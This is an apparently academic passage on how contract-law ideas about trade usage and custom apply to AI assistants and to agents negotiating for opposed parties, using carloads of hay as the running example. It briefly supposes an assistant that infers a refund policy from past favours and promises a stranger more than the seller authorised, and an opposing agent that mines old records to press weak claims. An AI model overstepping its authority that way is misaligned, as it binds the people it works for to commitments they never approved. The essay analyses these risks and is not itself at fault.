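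The concern about opportunism therefore applies only weakly to an assistant's questions. Schwartz and Scott worry that a party will invent a private meaning to escape a bad bargain, but a dealer who lies to the assistant about the size of a carload gets the wrong amount of hay. The dealer has an incentive to lie mainly after placing the order. A dealer who regrets it might claim that any competent assistant would have known that a carload was ten tons, particularly if the company that supplied the assistant might pay compensation. A saved record of the dealer's answer would make that claim harder to defend.

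Bernstein's concern about turning favours into duties matters more when an assistant deals with outsiders. Suppose a horse seller uses an assistant to answer customers. It reads years of emails in which the seller took back lame horses, infers a refund policy and tells a new buyer that a refund is due. The seller may have made those concessions only to valued customers, but the assistant has now offered the same thing to a stranger, perhaps in words that bind the seller. When a customer asks what the seller owes, the assistant should keep to the written policy or ask the seller before promising anything.

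Doubt about whether a convention exists applies much better to AI assistants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal can help with a trade term only as far as the trade has agreed on its meaning. If hay dealers disagree about the size of a carload, an assistant that is better at connecting instructions to shared norms still won't know which size a particular dealer has in mind. A user may also be unable to state a convention, as the merchants around Amarillo were. For example, a manager who asks for a report in "the standard format" may not be able to describe that format.

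In that situation, an open question such as "What do you mean by standard?" could fail. The assistant might do better to show the manager two short samples, because people can sometimes recognise a mistake in a practice they cannot put into words. A court has a harder task when a custom turns out not to exist, because it must still decide what two opposing parties agreed to, whereas the assistant needs only one person's choice.

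### Agents acting for opposed parties

Opportunism is again a concern when the Michigan supplier also uses an agent. On an order for 50 carloads, the ten-ton meaning lets the supplier ship 100 tons less. If the price per carload is fixed and a ton is worth $200 (an invented figure), the difference is worth $20,000. Bernstein's fertiliser seller needed a witness to allege a helpful usage. An agent could search old contracts and trade journals for one in minutes, at almost no cost, and do the same for every other term in the deal. Weak claims would become easier to make, while the other side would still have to spend time answering them.

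In Anthropic's guidance on agents that negotiate for different people, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing its interests. Claude need not follow another agent's instructions, and may treat that agent with suspicion if it is clearly adversarial. So if the supplier's agent says that ten tons is customary, the dealer's agent should treat this as a claim from an interested party and check it.

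Asking the dealer is no longer enough, because the dealer can say what to order but not what the supplier has agreed to. The two agents need to settle the point before they make the deal, and inferred conventions are most useful at this stage. Each agent can use what it knows about the trade to list the terms that people commonly misunderstand and propose a definition for each. Agents can exchange such a list quickly, so the drafting costs central to Kraus and Walt's argument should be lower than they are for people negotiating by telephone. If the deal later fails, whoever decides the dispute can apply the written definitions as end-game norms.

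Agents could also discourage favours. If the supplier's agent records every late payment the dealer accepts and cites them all in the next dispute, the dealer will soon tell its own agent never to be lenient. The parties could prevent this with a clause like the one in Cargill's fruit contract, under which past conduct created no additional duties. Each agent could then allow a few days' delay without giving up anything.

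When both agents run on the same model, they may not notice a disagreement between their firms. Both learned the convention from the same text, so each may assume that a carload is twelve tons and see no reason to raise it. If the supplier's staff load ten tons to a carload, the firms may not discover the difference until the hay arrives.
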